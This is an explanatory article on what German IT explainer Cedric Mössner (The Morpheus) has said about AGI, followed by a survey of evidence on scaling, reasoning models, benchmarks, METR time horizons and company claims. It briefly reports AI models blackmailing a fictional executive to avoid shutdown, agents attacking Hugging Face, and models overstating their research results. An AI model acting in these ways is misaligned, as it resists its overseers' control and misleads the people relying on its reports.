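# Cedric Mössner's videos on whether and when AGI will arrive

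## Who Cedric Mössner is and what the AGI question means

Cedric Mössner is a German computer scientist who explains computing, IT security and artificial intelligence to a general audience, mostly on YouTube as The Morpheus. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, AI that can match people across nearly all intellectual tasks, whereas a chess program or a spam filter can do only one. Researchers, companies and forecasters disagree about whether and when anyone will build such a system, and explainers like Mössner help bring that disagreement to people outside the field.

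Cedric Mössner studied computer science in Karlsruhe, focusing on cryptography, IT security and machine learning, and has taught since 2012, according to a short biography on the cryptocurrency news site BTC-ECHO. On Mastodon, where he uses the name The Morpheus, his motto translates as "complicated IT, simply explained, since 2012", and he lists tech, cybersecurity and AI as the news he covers. He runs two YouTube channels, The Morpheus Tutorials and The Morpheus. The first had over 250,000 subscribers and the second over 150,000, according to the author notes in a German beginners' book on IT by Kaselow, Pusch, Schmidt and seven others, including Mössner. The notes are undated, so the numbers may have changed.

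Mössner also has a podcast, The Morpheus Tutorials' *Speak 1337*, in which he talks about computer science, data protection, security and anything else he finds worth mentioning, often with an expert guest. At least two episodes dealt with AI policy. Speak 1337's *Was die Politik zu Deepfakes, KI-Einsatz und co plant Mit Emily Büning* (2023) is a conversation of nearly an hour and a half with Büning, then political director of the German Greens. Speak 1337's *Patrick Breyer über die GEFAHREN des AI ACTs* (2023) followed about six weeks later. In that forty-minute episode, Breyer, a Pirate Party member of the European Parliament, discusses the dangers of the EU's AI law, which was still a draft at the time.

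His programming courses go back further. Comidoc's *Cedric Mössner* lists 37 active courses under his name, most of them on programming languages, web development and security, though Comidoc is an aggregator and its listing isn't proof. One is a six-and-a-half-hour course on building six neural networks in PyTorch, last updated in January 2018. Another, from 2021, teaches TensorFlow to Python programmers. PyTorch and TensorFlow are software libraries for building neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour comes from large numbers of adjustable values instead of hand-written rules. If the dates are right, Mössner was teaching people to build such networks well before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. That is evidence of his competence but not of what he expects of AGI, since people who have built neural networks for decades disagree sharply about it.

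The beginners' book by Pusch, Schmidt and colleagues is a closer lead. According to its contents list, the chapter on AI ends with about nine pages on the future of the technology. Every other chapter has a single named author, and none of them is Mössner or Rachel-Sarah Sircar, a developer and AI consultant, so these two probably wrote the AI chapter together. Even if they did, a joint chapter wouldn't show which of them held a given opinion.

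### What an explainer video can show about its maker

A video of this kind is an awkward source for its maker's views. The title and thumbnail are designed to attract clicks. The spoken part may contain the maker's own argument, but much of it often reports what somebody else has claimed, usually a company with a new model.

On 2 September 2026 the blogger Christian Spaan, in *Opus 4.6 für die Heim-Grafikkarte!* ("Opus 4.6 for the home graphics card!"), reposted a video from The Morpheus. Opus 4.6 is one of Anthropic's large Claude models, which run in data centres. Read literally, the title means that a hobbyist can now run it at home. But the description is about a different and much smaller model, Qwen 3.8 with 27 billion parameters, and consists of two questions: does this really change how we can use AI, or not quite yet? The description leaves the answer open, so the title does not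 establish Mössner's opinion.

The same caution applies even more to AGI, because the word itself draws viewers. A video titled "AGI in 2027!" (an invented example) could contain a defence of that date, an argument against it, or a discussion of someone else's forecast with no verdict.

s3nnet's *OpenAI stellt die Informatik-Forschung auf den Kopf?!*, a post of 9 November 2026 on Spaan's blog, presents a Morpheus video whose title translates as "OpenAI is turning computer science research upside down?!" The video's description appears to be in Mössner's own words, since its writer mentions having studied computer science. It opens with "OpenAI schreibt" ("OpenAI writes") and attributes to OpenAI the claim that the company's AI has refuted a basic assumption of the field.

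The assumption is the exponential time hypothesis (ETH). It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether *n* yes-or-no variables can be set to satisfy every condition on a list, where each condition involves three of the variables. Trying all the settings takes about 2ⁿ steps. Better algorithms need roughly 1.3ⁿ, which is still exponential. Under ETH, exponential growth is unavoidable because, for some constant *c* greater than 1, no algorithm can solve every case in fewer than about *c*ⁿ steps. Theorists have used ETH to derive many results of the form "if ETH holds, then this other problem has no fast solution either".

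According to its chapter marks, the video spends its first fifteen and a half minutes explaining what ETH is, the next eight and a half on the refutation, and about five on what no longer holds as a result. The last chapter, on who does the work, starts after 29 minutes. Most of the first half hour is therefore teaching and reporting. If Mössner gives his own judgement of what the result means for AI, it is more likely to come in the later chapters, so a viewer who stopped after the explanation might miss it.

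Breyer's comments on the podcast about the dangers of the AI Act are Breyer's own views. They don't show what the host thinks, because a host can invite a guest out of agreement, disagreement or curiosity.

Establishing what Mössner believes about AGI requires a dated statement from him, with enough context to show what he means by the term. The material on him here consists of biographies, profile lines, podcast notes, a course listing, a book's contents list, and the titles and descriptions of videos. It includes no videos, transcripts, social media posts or podcast recordings, and it doesn't include the text of the book chapter. His videos may well contain plain statements about AGI.

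### The terms of the argument

Most of the current argument about AGI concerns large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT. These are neural networks that developers train to predict text. Developers cut the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the network assigns a probability to every token that might come next. After "The capital of France is", a decent model puts most of the probability on "Paris". Training adjusts the network's internal values, called parameters, so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. The usual measure of error is the negative logarithm of that probability, averaged over the text, so a model that always gave the right token a probability of 1 would have an error of zero. Further training on good answers and on people's ratings then turns the text predictor into an assistant.

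Sceptics about AGI often argue that a system that only predicts the next word has no grasp of what the words are about. The standard reply is that predicting the next word can be as hard as the problem the text deals with. To predict the murderer's name at the end of a detective story, or the last line of a proof, a model would have to do something that amounts to working it out. Both sides agree on how the training works but disagree about how capable a system it can produce.

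Scaling means improving models by using more computing power, more data and more parameters. The error tends to fall along a smooth curve, but each further reduction takes much more computing power. If the part of the error that computing power can remove shrinks in proportion to *C*^(−0.05), where *C* is the amount of computing, then ten times the computing removes about 11 per cent of it, and removing 11 per cent of what remains takes another factor of ten. Prediction error is also not the same as ability, and a small drop in error may go with a large jump on one task and no change on another. Someone who expects AGI from scaling alone is therefore also betting that lower error will bring the necessary abilities.

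A reasoning model is a language model that developers have trained to work through intermediate steps before it answers. Given 17 × 24, it might work out 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68, then add them to get 408. The training rewards chains of steps that end in a correct answer, so it suits mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the result. Reasoning models also let developers use more computing power while the model works on its answer, as well as during training. This makes the claim that "scaling has hit a wall" ambiguous. It may refer only to bigger training runs or also to longer reasoning, and it could be true of just one of them.

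Researchers compare models with benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks that yield a score. A high score shows that a model can do those tasks under those conditions. It does not by itself establish general ability, particularly if the training data included the questions or similar ones. Another widely used measure, the time horizon, is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. It is easy to misread as a forecast. A model with an eight-hour time horizon succeeds at about half of the tasks that would take a skilled person eight hours, though the model may need only twenty minutes for them.

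### What would count as AGI

German-speaking audiences often hear AGI called "starke KI" (strong AI). In a teaching video on the history of the term AI, Universität Leipzig contrasts it with "schwache KI" (weak AI), which people have trained for specific tasks such as image recognition or web search. Strong AI would be a machine that can think like a human and develop itself further on its own. Large language models fit neither category well. A single model can translate, write programs and explain tax law, so it isn't limited to one specific task, but few people would say that this alone means it thinks like a human.

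Definitions of AGI differ mainly in what they require. The one given at the start, matching people across nearly all intellectual tasks, requires breadth of performance. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which makes the test economic and requires the system to work largely by itself.

Suppose a system could handle any written problem as well as a competent professional, including drafting contracts, diagnosing patients from case notes, proving theorems and translating poetry. But it has no body, and someone has to check its progress and restart it every few hours. This system has a strong claim to be AGI under the first definition. It falls short of OpenAI's definition because it is not highly autonomous, and perhaps also because a large share of paid work is physical, such as nursing, cooking, building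 and driving.

The reverse is also possible. A second system could run most offices and, through robots, most farms and warehouses, for months without supervision and better than the people who used to do it. But it might fail to learn an unfamiliar kind of puzzle from two or three worked examples, which a ten-year-old could do. This system would count as AGI under OpenAI's definition but not under the first one, at least if "nearly all intellectual tasks" includes learning new puzzles from a few examples, as most people would probably say it does.

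The Leipzig definition would classify the two systems differently again. If their parameters stay fixed after training, neither develops itself further, however well it works. Because that definition concerns thinking as well as results, someone could accept that a machine does everything an expert does and still deny that it is AGI, arguing that it merely imitates thought, and no benchmark would settle that disagreement. Even the performance definition doesn't specify which "people" a system must match, and matching a good doctor at medicine is much harder than matching the average adult, which is easy.

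A timeline is a forecast of when AGI, or some other level of AI, will arrive, and a careful one includes a probability. Without one, "AGI by 2030" may mean that the speaker thinks it nearly certain, more likely than not, or just too likely to ignore. A timeline also needs a definition of what is being forecast. The same forecaster can consistently give a 50% chance by 2030 to a system that matches professionals at written work, and a 50% chance by 2045 to one that outperforms people at most paid work, including physical work. So if a commentator names an early date in one video and a late one in the next, new evidence may have changed their mind, or they may have been forecasting two different things.

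## What Mössner says about AGI and its arrival

Mössner gives no date for AGI in any traceable statement, nor does he say whether he expects it. The closest thing is a set of five short descriptions of Morpheus videos, which Spaan reposted on his blog between 2 September and 2 December 2026. Four are in the first person singular, so Mössner probably wrote them himself. None of the five contains the word "AGI" or "superintelligence", or makes a forecast. They are reactions, mostly phrased as questions, to what AI systems were doing that autumn. The ones about AI in research come closest to the question of AGI.

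### Machines that do research

s3nnet reproduces the question that ends the description of Mössner's November video on the exponential time hypothesis. He asks what actually happens when a machine can simply overturn a basic assumption like this one, and who does all the work. His word "wenn" can mean "when" or "if", so the question doesn't settle whether he thinks a machine has done it. Two consecutive chapter titles, "Die Widerlegung" (the refutation) and "Was jetzt fällt" (what falls now), suggest that he does, since neither has a question mark. Someone who doubted OpenAI's result would probably have hedged there, though short titles leave little room for hedging.

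Accepting the refutation wouldn't commit him to AGI, since a system could overturn a famous hypothesis and still be very bad at planning a hospital's shifts. "Who does all the work" is also ambiguous. He may mean the theorists who now have to check which results that relied on the hypothesis still hold, or he may mean that machines are taking over the research itself. The second reading would bear more directly on AGI, because research is among the harder of the "nearly all intellectual tasks" that AGI would have to perform.

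Mössner returned to the subject about three weeks later. s3nnet's 2 December post, *Die Monopolisierung der Forschung* ("The monopolisation of research"), presents a video for which he ran one of OpenAI's proofs on his own computer. He writes that the computer was done before he had finished the abstract, and asks whether we are turning into "Haustiere" (pets) who use results they no longer understand.

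The proof was in Lean, a language for writing mathematics in a form that a computer can check. A Lean proof states the theorem and the argument in formal notation, and a small program rejects it if any step doesn't follow from the earlier ones by fixed rules. Checking a proof usually takes far less computation than finding one, just as it is quicker to check a completed sudoku than to solve one. A home computer can therefore confirm a proof that may have taken a data centre to find, though its owner may learn nothing about why the theorem is true.

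Somebody also has to check what the theorem states. Suppose a Lean theorem states that an algorithm sorts any list in remarkably few steps, but the definition of a step leaves out comparisons between items. Lean would accept a valid proof of this worthless result, because it checks the reasoning and not whether the definitions mean what people assume. Mössner may well discuss this, since the video has a chapter called "Wer prüft das alles?" (who checks all this?) and ends with one called "Vertrauen ohne Verstehen" (trust without understanding), but the titles don't reveal his answers.

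Mössner uses "pets" to mean people who use results without being able to follow them, which could happen even with a system that only proves theorems. Elon Musk and others have used the comparison more broadly, to describe life under superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. In their version, people become pets because machines are better at everything and make the decisions.

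He probably writes "no longer" because there might be no human being who understands a proof that one machine has found and another has checked. Nearly everyone with a phone already relies on cryptography they couldn't explain, but some people can explain it.

The title also raises a worry about who owns the machines. If only a few companies have systems that can produce such results, they could end up controlling a good deal of research. Someone who thinks AGI is fifty years away could share that concern, so it doesn't show when Mössner expects AGI to arrive.

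### Scaling, reasoning and benchmarks

On what he would count as AGI, nothing is on record.

The September video about Qwen 3.8 comes closest to addressing scaling. A model with 27 billion parameters needs about 13.5 gigabytes of memory at four bits per parameter, so it can fit on a good home graphics card. If a model of that size matched one of Anthropic's large ones, as the video's title implies, better training would have achieved what used to take a much bigger model. That would be evidence about how few resources developers need to reproduce an existing level of ability. Whether even larger models would reach AGI is a separate question, which Mössner doesn't raise in the description that Spaan reposted.

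He asks there how people can use AI and doesn't mention scores. This might mean he puts little weight on benchmarks, but one question isn't enough to tell, and he has no recorded statement about benchmark results.

The video on AI bias comes closest to the dispute over whether models reason. According to s3nnet's *Was hat es mit dem KI-Bias wirklich auf sich?* ("What is AI bias really about?"), a post of 21 November, the video started from a viral trend in August in which people typed "I am alone with a ..." followed by a nationality. Google's AI sometimes suggested tea and small talk and sometimes the police. Mössner asks whether the AI is simply as prejudiced as the internet it learned from. One chapter is called "Ein Detail kippt den Rat" (one detail tips the advice).

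Sceptics use this sort of result to argue that models match patterns instead of reasoning. If the advice changes with a nationality that is irrelevant to the situation, then something other than thinking about the situation has produced it. But prejudiced people do the same, and nobody concludes that they can't reason at all. It also matters which model gave the answers, since an AI feature built for quick replies may not use a reasoning model. Mössner takes no side on this in the description.

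### What companies announce

In November Mössner presented the refutation as OpenAI's claim, and for the December video he himself ran a proof from the company. That is a sensible way to treat a company's claim when it comes with something to check, but a chief executive's forecast of AGI within three years comes with nothing to run. We therefore can't infer from how he handled the proof what he thinks of such forecasts, and he has no recorded comment on one by OpenAI or any other company.

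Mössner's only plain verdict in the five descriptions is that he found "the OpenAI Hugging Face attack" extremely fascinating from a technical point of view, as quoted by Spaan in *Wie 1200 Agents HuggingFace hacken* ("How 1,200 agents hack Hugging Face"), a post of 7 September. Hugging Face is a platform where developers share AI models and data, and agents are AI systems that use software tools to carry out long tasks by themselves. Agents that can mount an attack without much help are somewhat relevant to AGI, particularly under OpenAI's definition, which requires autonomy. But Mössner's remark is about the engineering, and it doesn't show whether he found the attack frightening or thought the press exaggerated it.

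### A video on AI panic that may not be his

The autumn video with the most promising title may not be Mössner's. Spaan presented it on 1 November in the post *Was ist dran an der KI-Panik?* ("Is there anything to the AI panic?"), which credits it to Linux Guides, although it is hosted on Mössner's own video server. The server is weak evidence of who made it, because two of the videos that Spaan credits to The Morpheus link to a different one. The description resembles Mössner's others from that month, with a personal opening (about an aunt who is afraid of the subject), a closing question and a list of chapters. Spaan may have put the wrong name on the video, or somebody else may have made it. Until someone confirms who is speaking, its contents can't count as Mössner's view.

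The opening chapter is "Meine Grafikkarte erpresst Kyle" (my graphics card blackmails Kyle). The title probably refers to an experiment Anthropic published in 2025, in which AI models blackmailed a fictional executive called Kyle to avoid being shut down. The presenter seems to have tried something similar with a model at home. Later chapters cover who tests the large models and what has already happened outside the laboratory. The next chapter, "Weltuntergang in Prozent" (the end of the world in per cent), lasts nearly seven minutes and is presumably about how likely people think it is that AI will cause a catastrophe.

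Even if the speaker is Mössner and he gives his own estimate of the chance of catastrophe from AGI, that wouldn't be a forecast of whether AGI will arrive. An estimate of 10%, for example, could mean he thinks AGI is certain to arrive and has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, or that he thinks it has only a 20% chance of arriving and a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe if it does.

### Whether his view has changed

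Spaan reposted all five descriptions within three months, a short period in which to look for a change of mind, and there is no earlier statement to compare them with. The Morpheus Tutorials lists an episode of the podcast from 22 March 2024, about six months before OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1. That episode is a conversation with Nico Werner about cybersecurity, and none of its twenty chapter titles mentions AI, so it is not a useful baseline.

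The descriptions don't establish that Mössner's view changed between September and December. In September he doubted whether a new model changed much, and in December he was uneasy about people becoming pets. But the first remark is about a small model for home use and the second is about what OpenAI's AI can prove, so he could have held both views at once. The November and December videos on research are closer in subject, but in both descriptions he asks a question without answering it. No criticism of his views on AGI is on record.

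## The evidence on scaling, reasoning models, benchmarks and company claims

Mössner has no recorded position on when AGI will arrive, but many researchers, forecasters and companies do. They disagree mainly about how far scaling can go, what reasoning models' scores mean, how fast AI is improving, and how much to believe the companies that build it.

### How far scaling can go

The case that scaling will soon lead to AGI rests on prediction error, which developers call loss or log-perplexity. In November 2026 OpenAI published this measure for its models going back to GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that most AI techniques merely harness an intelligence that comes from pretraining, the stage in which a network learns to predict text. If he is right, falling loss is the best sign of growing intelligence.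 OpenAI's loss has lately been falling much faster than before.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, about seven times as fast. If the logarithms are natural, the probability that a model typically gives to the right next token used to grow by about 2% a year in relative terms and now grows by about 17%. Raschka (2026) took the data as support for the title of his article, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*.

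But there are only thirteen models, so the steep line depends on a handful from a single year. The test text is also code from OpenAI's codebase, and a model could get better at predicting that code without improving much at anything else. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that pretraining loss doesn't capture the effects of reinforcement learning, the later stage that uses rewards to train a model to solve science problems or write programs.

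An older doubt is that better prediction produces the wrong kind of ability. Three German researchers discussed it at a press briefing in August 2025, a week after OpenAI released GPT-5. Science Media Center Germany published the transcript as *Sind Sprachmodelle ein Weg zu genereller künstlicher Intelligenz?* (2025) ("Are language models a path to artificial general intelligence?"). Michael Franke, a linguist at Tübingen, was enthusiastic about language models but expected human-like generalisation to need deep conceptual changes. He gave the example of a small model that learns chess from lists of moves. It picks up where the pieces stand and how they may move. If someone invents a new piece, a human player can learn it from two or three examples, but the model would need almost complete retraining.

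Holger Hoos, an AI researcher at Aachen, said that systems like GPT-5 were still very bad at logical reasoning compared with people. That claim has not held up, since AI now helps to prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations. Thilo Hagendorff, who studies AI ethics and safety at Stuttgart, was more accurate when he called the disappointment over GPT-5 a mood swing and pointed to the clear upward trend of the previous few years. Franke's objection is harder to dismiss, because we can't infer from a lower loss on code how quickly a model would learn the new chess piece.

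Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, also writes that algorithmic progress, meaning better methods, has dominated the growth in AI capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and public estimates of the computing power used have typically been too high. (Ten thousand chips, each doing 10¹⁵ operations a second, would take nearly four months to do 10²⁶.) So progress probably won't stop just because bigger training runs become too expensive. But Kaplan calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Researchers need it to try out new methods, so a shortage of chips could still slow progress.

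Better data may matter more than better training recipes. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, took a public training recipe and a public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained small models on the combinations, and compared their scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Newer data cut the computing power needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and newer recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. If the two gains multiply, the total is 44-fold, or slightly less than a doubling every year. Their largest runs used 10¹⁹ operations, a ten-millionth of 10²⁶, so the split may differ at the frontier. If it doesn't, the supply of good data could become a bottleneck, particularly for work that people rarely write down.

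A developer could resolve much of this by publishing each model's loss on many kinds of text and the computing power used for it, then testing how many examples each model needs to learn something really new. If loss kept falling while the number of examples stayed high, Franke would be right about what scaling leaves out.

### What the scores of reasoning models mean

ARC-AGI is a benchmark for the ability Franke had in mind. Each task shows a few pairs of small coloured grids, one before and one after a change. The solver has to work out the rule behind the change and apply it to a new grid. An invented example of such a rule is "fill every closed shape with red". Most people find these puzzles easy without training. Memorised knowledge does not help much because the rules vary from task to task.

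Language models did badly on the ARC-AGI benchmark for years. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o only 5% in 2024. *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), published by ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, reports that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7% in December 2024 within the $10,000 cost limit. It scored 87.5% with about 172 times as much computing power, making 1,024 attempts per task instead of 6. The extra computing roughly halved the failures, from 24.3% to 12.5%, but raised the cost from about $26 a task to $4,560. ARC Prize had paid people about $5 a task.

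This is some of the best evidence for the view that AGI is near. A new way of training and using models raised the score by 70 points, after four years of bigger models had barely raised it. The effect extended beyond puzzles. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models. Epoch AI found that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, had grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before.

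ARC Prize did not call o3 AGI. The model still failed some very easy tasks, and early tests suggested that it might score under 30% on the benchmark's next version, ARC-AGI-2, on which a smart person would get over 95%. OpenAI had also trained the tested model on 75% of the public training puzzles, so it had already seen the format. ARC Prize thinks AGI will have arrived when nobody can create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. No score on a single benchmark could meet that standard, because somebody might still come up with a new kind of puzzle that only people find easy.

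Franke noted at the August 2025 briefing that GPT-5 did much worse on ARC-AGI-2 than Grok, a rival model. The field moves so fast that both results are now out of date, and we can't infer from them how the models of late 2026 would do.

SWE-bench Verified, once the standard test of programming ability, consists of real problems from open-source software projects. The model writes a fix, and automatic tests check whether it works. In February 2026 OpenAI said that the benchmark had lost its value, according to Epoch AI's page about it. Models had seen some of the problems during training, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

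The two faults make each other worse. Suppose a test accepts a fix only if it uses a certain function name, which the problem description never mentions. A model that works out its own fix will fail, while one that remembers the original will pass. Near the top of the scale, a higher score may therefore reflect a better memory, so a rise from, say, 80% to 85% on such a benchmark is very weak evidence about AGI. This doesn't mean the models can't program, and a model held back by faulty tests may be better than its score indicates.

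Better evidence would come from new tasks that stay secret until the test, with a cost limit and human results on the same tasks. Sceptics would find it hard to explain away a model that kept matching people on new kinds of tasks at a similar cost.

### How fast AI is improving

The most cited evidence that AGI is close is METR's time horizon. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months on largely software tasks. It was about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Doubling every 3.6 months means growing about tenfold a year (2^(12/3.6) ≈ 10). If the trend holds, the horizon will reach about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks, by late 2027.

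We can't use that calculation to predict when AGI will arrive, because nobody has established how many hours would amount to AGI. If we choose 2,000 hours, about a year of full-time work, the horizon would get there in about 22 months at the current pace, in the autumn of 2028. At the older pace of one doubling every seven months, which METR (2026) gave for 2019 to 2025, it would get there in mid-2030. A model that reached 2,000 hours would still fail at half of the tasks of that length, and might be no good at work that doesn't resemble programming.

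The measurements are also less certain than the smooth curve suggests. As of January, METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, a post on the forum LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that errors in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction but changed the doubling time by less than 10%. At the current pace, horizons grow by a factor of 2.3 in only about four months, so a forecast depends much more on whether that pace lasts than on these errors.

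Past doublings may not have been equally hard, either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI models on 228 tasks. For the models, tasks that take people 2 minutes were nearly as hard as those that take 30. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Beyond half an hour, the relationship between task length and difficulty is more regular, so this is no reason to expect a slowdown now.

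Forecasters have also had trouble predicting the pace. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra guessed that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. By March, a new model had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours (plausible range 5.3 to 66), up from 5, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called her forecast much too conservative. In November, METR reported a horizon of 27 hours, which is close to her original guess, but METR had changed the tasks by then, so the two numbers aren't strictly comparable.

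A more serious doubt is whether any of this carries over to ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared extrapolations of METR's trend with data on how employees use AI inside OpenAI and Google. He looked at the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, a stricter standard than METR's usual 50%. By his extrapolation, the best models should have managed 26.7-hour tasks on 1 September. That was 133 times his central estimate for OpenAI (about 12 minutes) and 177 times the one for Google (about 9 minutes). When he compared the same models, he still found gaps of 33 and 41 times. Naam addresses the objection that some of what employees ask for may be impossible, which may explain part of the gap. Even if it explained most of the gap, a large difference would remain.

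METR has found a similar weakness in tasks that call for judgement. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review article, reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR rates newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas models from a year earlier were "clearly below the bar".

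Two results from the same autumn show how uneven this is. In November 2026 AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers and probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. A month earlier, Epoch AI had published *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, which tested whether models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they hadn't seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 2%, and both overstated their results. Two newer models, which already knew of the method, did better but didn't fully solve the task.

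The most likely explanation is the kind of feedback available. Reasoning models train on problems with checkable answers, which mathematics provides. Someone looking for a better training method, by contrast, has to decide which ideas deserve an expensive experiment and then interpret noisy results. If AGI must match people across nearly all intellectual tasks, the Riemann proof removes one of the most popular reasons for doubt, that these systems can't do original reasoning, but leaves the question of judgement open. A reliable trend in performance on hard-to-check work would help answer it, but Matt Putz of METR expects such trends to remain difficult to establish.

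### What companies claim

OpenAI introduced GPT-5 in August 2025, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested in the launch broadcast that it could be a step towards AGI. The moderator of the German briefing mentioned the remark without defining AGI, and added that it isn't clear what the term means. Under the economic definition in OpenAI's charter, GPT-5 was plainly not AGI, but the claim that it was a step is almost impossible to refute, since any improvement could count as one. Whether it was a step depends on what comes later. Within a week of the launch, Franke said that the model hadn't fulfilled the promises about AGI made before its release, and that OpenAI was now mostly optimising a product.

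A second OpenAI claim is easier to check. In autumn 2025 the company set a goal of having an automated "research intern" by September 2026. It announced in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (6 September 2026) that, by its own measurements, it had met the goal. By "intern" it meant a system that can do clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

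OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), published in November, suggests that the intern's abilities are rather uneven. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the company estimated that in October its agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help, up from 23% in March, and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13%. Agents succeeded at 79% of the work of monitoring training runs but only 25% of the work of writing code for running finished models.

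None of this strictly contradicts the September announcement. OpenAI had promised an intern that works under direction, and its definition included tasks that take days without requiring the system to finish all of them. But someone who took "research intern" to mean a dependable junior colleague would have expected it to finish more than 35% of day-long tasks. On the other hand, that share nearly tripled in seven months. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that some researchers use up to $23,000 worth of coding agents a day, far more than an intern's wage.

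OpenAI's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. That wouldn't be AGI under the charter's definition either, because it would cover one profession and work under human supervision. It matters for timing because it could lead to recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up AI research and the better AI that results speeds it up further. If that happens, forecasts based on past trends could place AGI far too late.

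Some evidence suggests that it has started to. METR examined Anthropic's internal data in October 2026 and estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the speed-up. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises these findings and adds that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders can't check the estimate and have to trust METR, though that is better than having to trust Anthropic.

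The main reason to doubt a rapid loop is that AI doesn't speed up every part of research. Suppose coding takes 40% of a project's time and AI makes it ten times faster. The project then takes 60% + 4% = 64% of the original time, so it runs only about 1.6 times as fast. Even infinitely fast coding would raise that to just 1.7. OpenAI also expects overall progress to lag behind measures such as the amount of code written, and says that people still set the priorities and judge which ideas to pursue. The argument becomes much weaker if AI learns to do those things too, so the results on judgement are especially important.

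OpenAI's 2028 goal of an automated researcher would be a fair test if the company published now which tasks the system must complete, how often and at what cost. The company would also have to let an outside evaluator run the test and publish the results.
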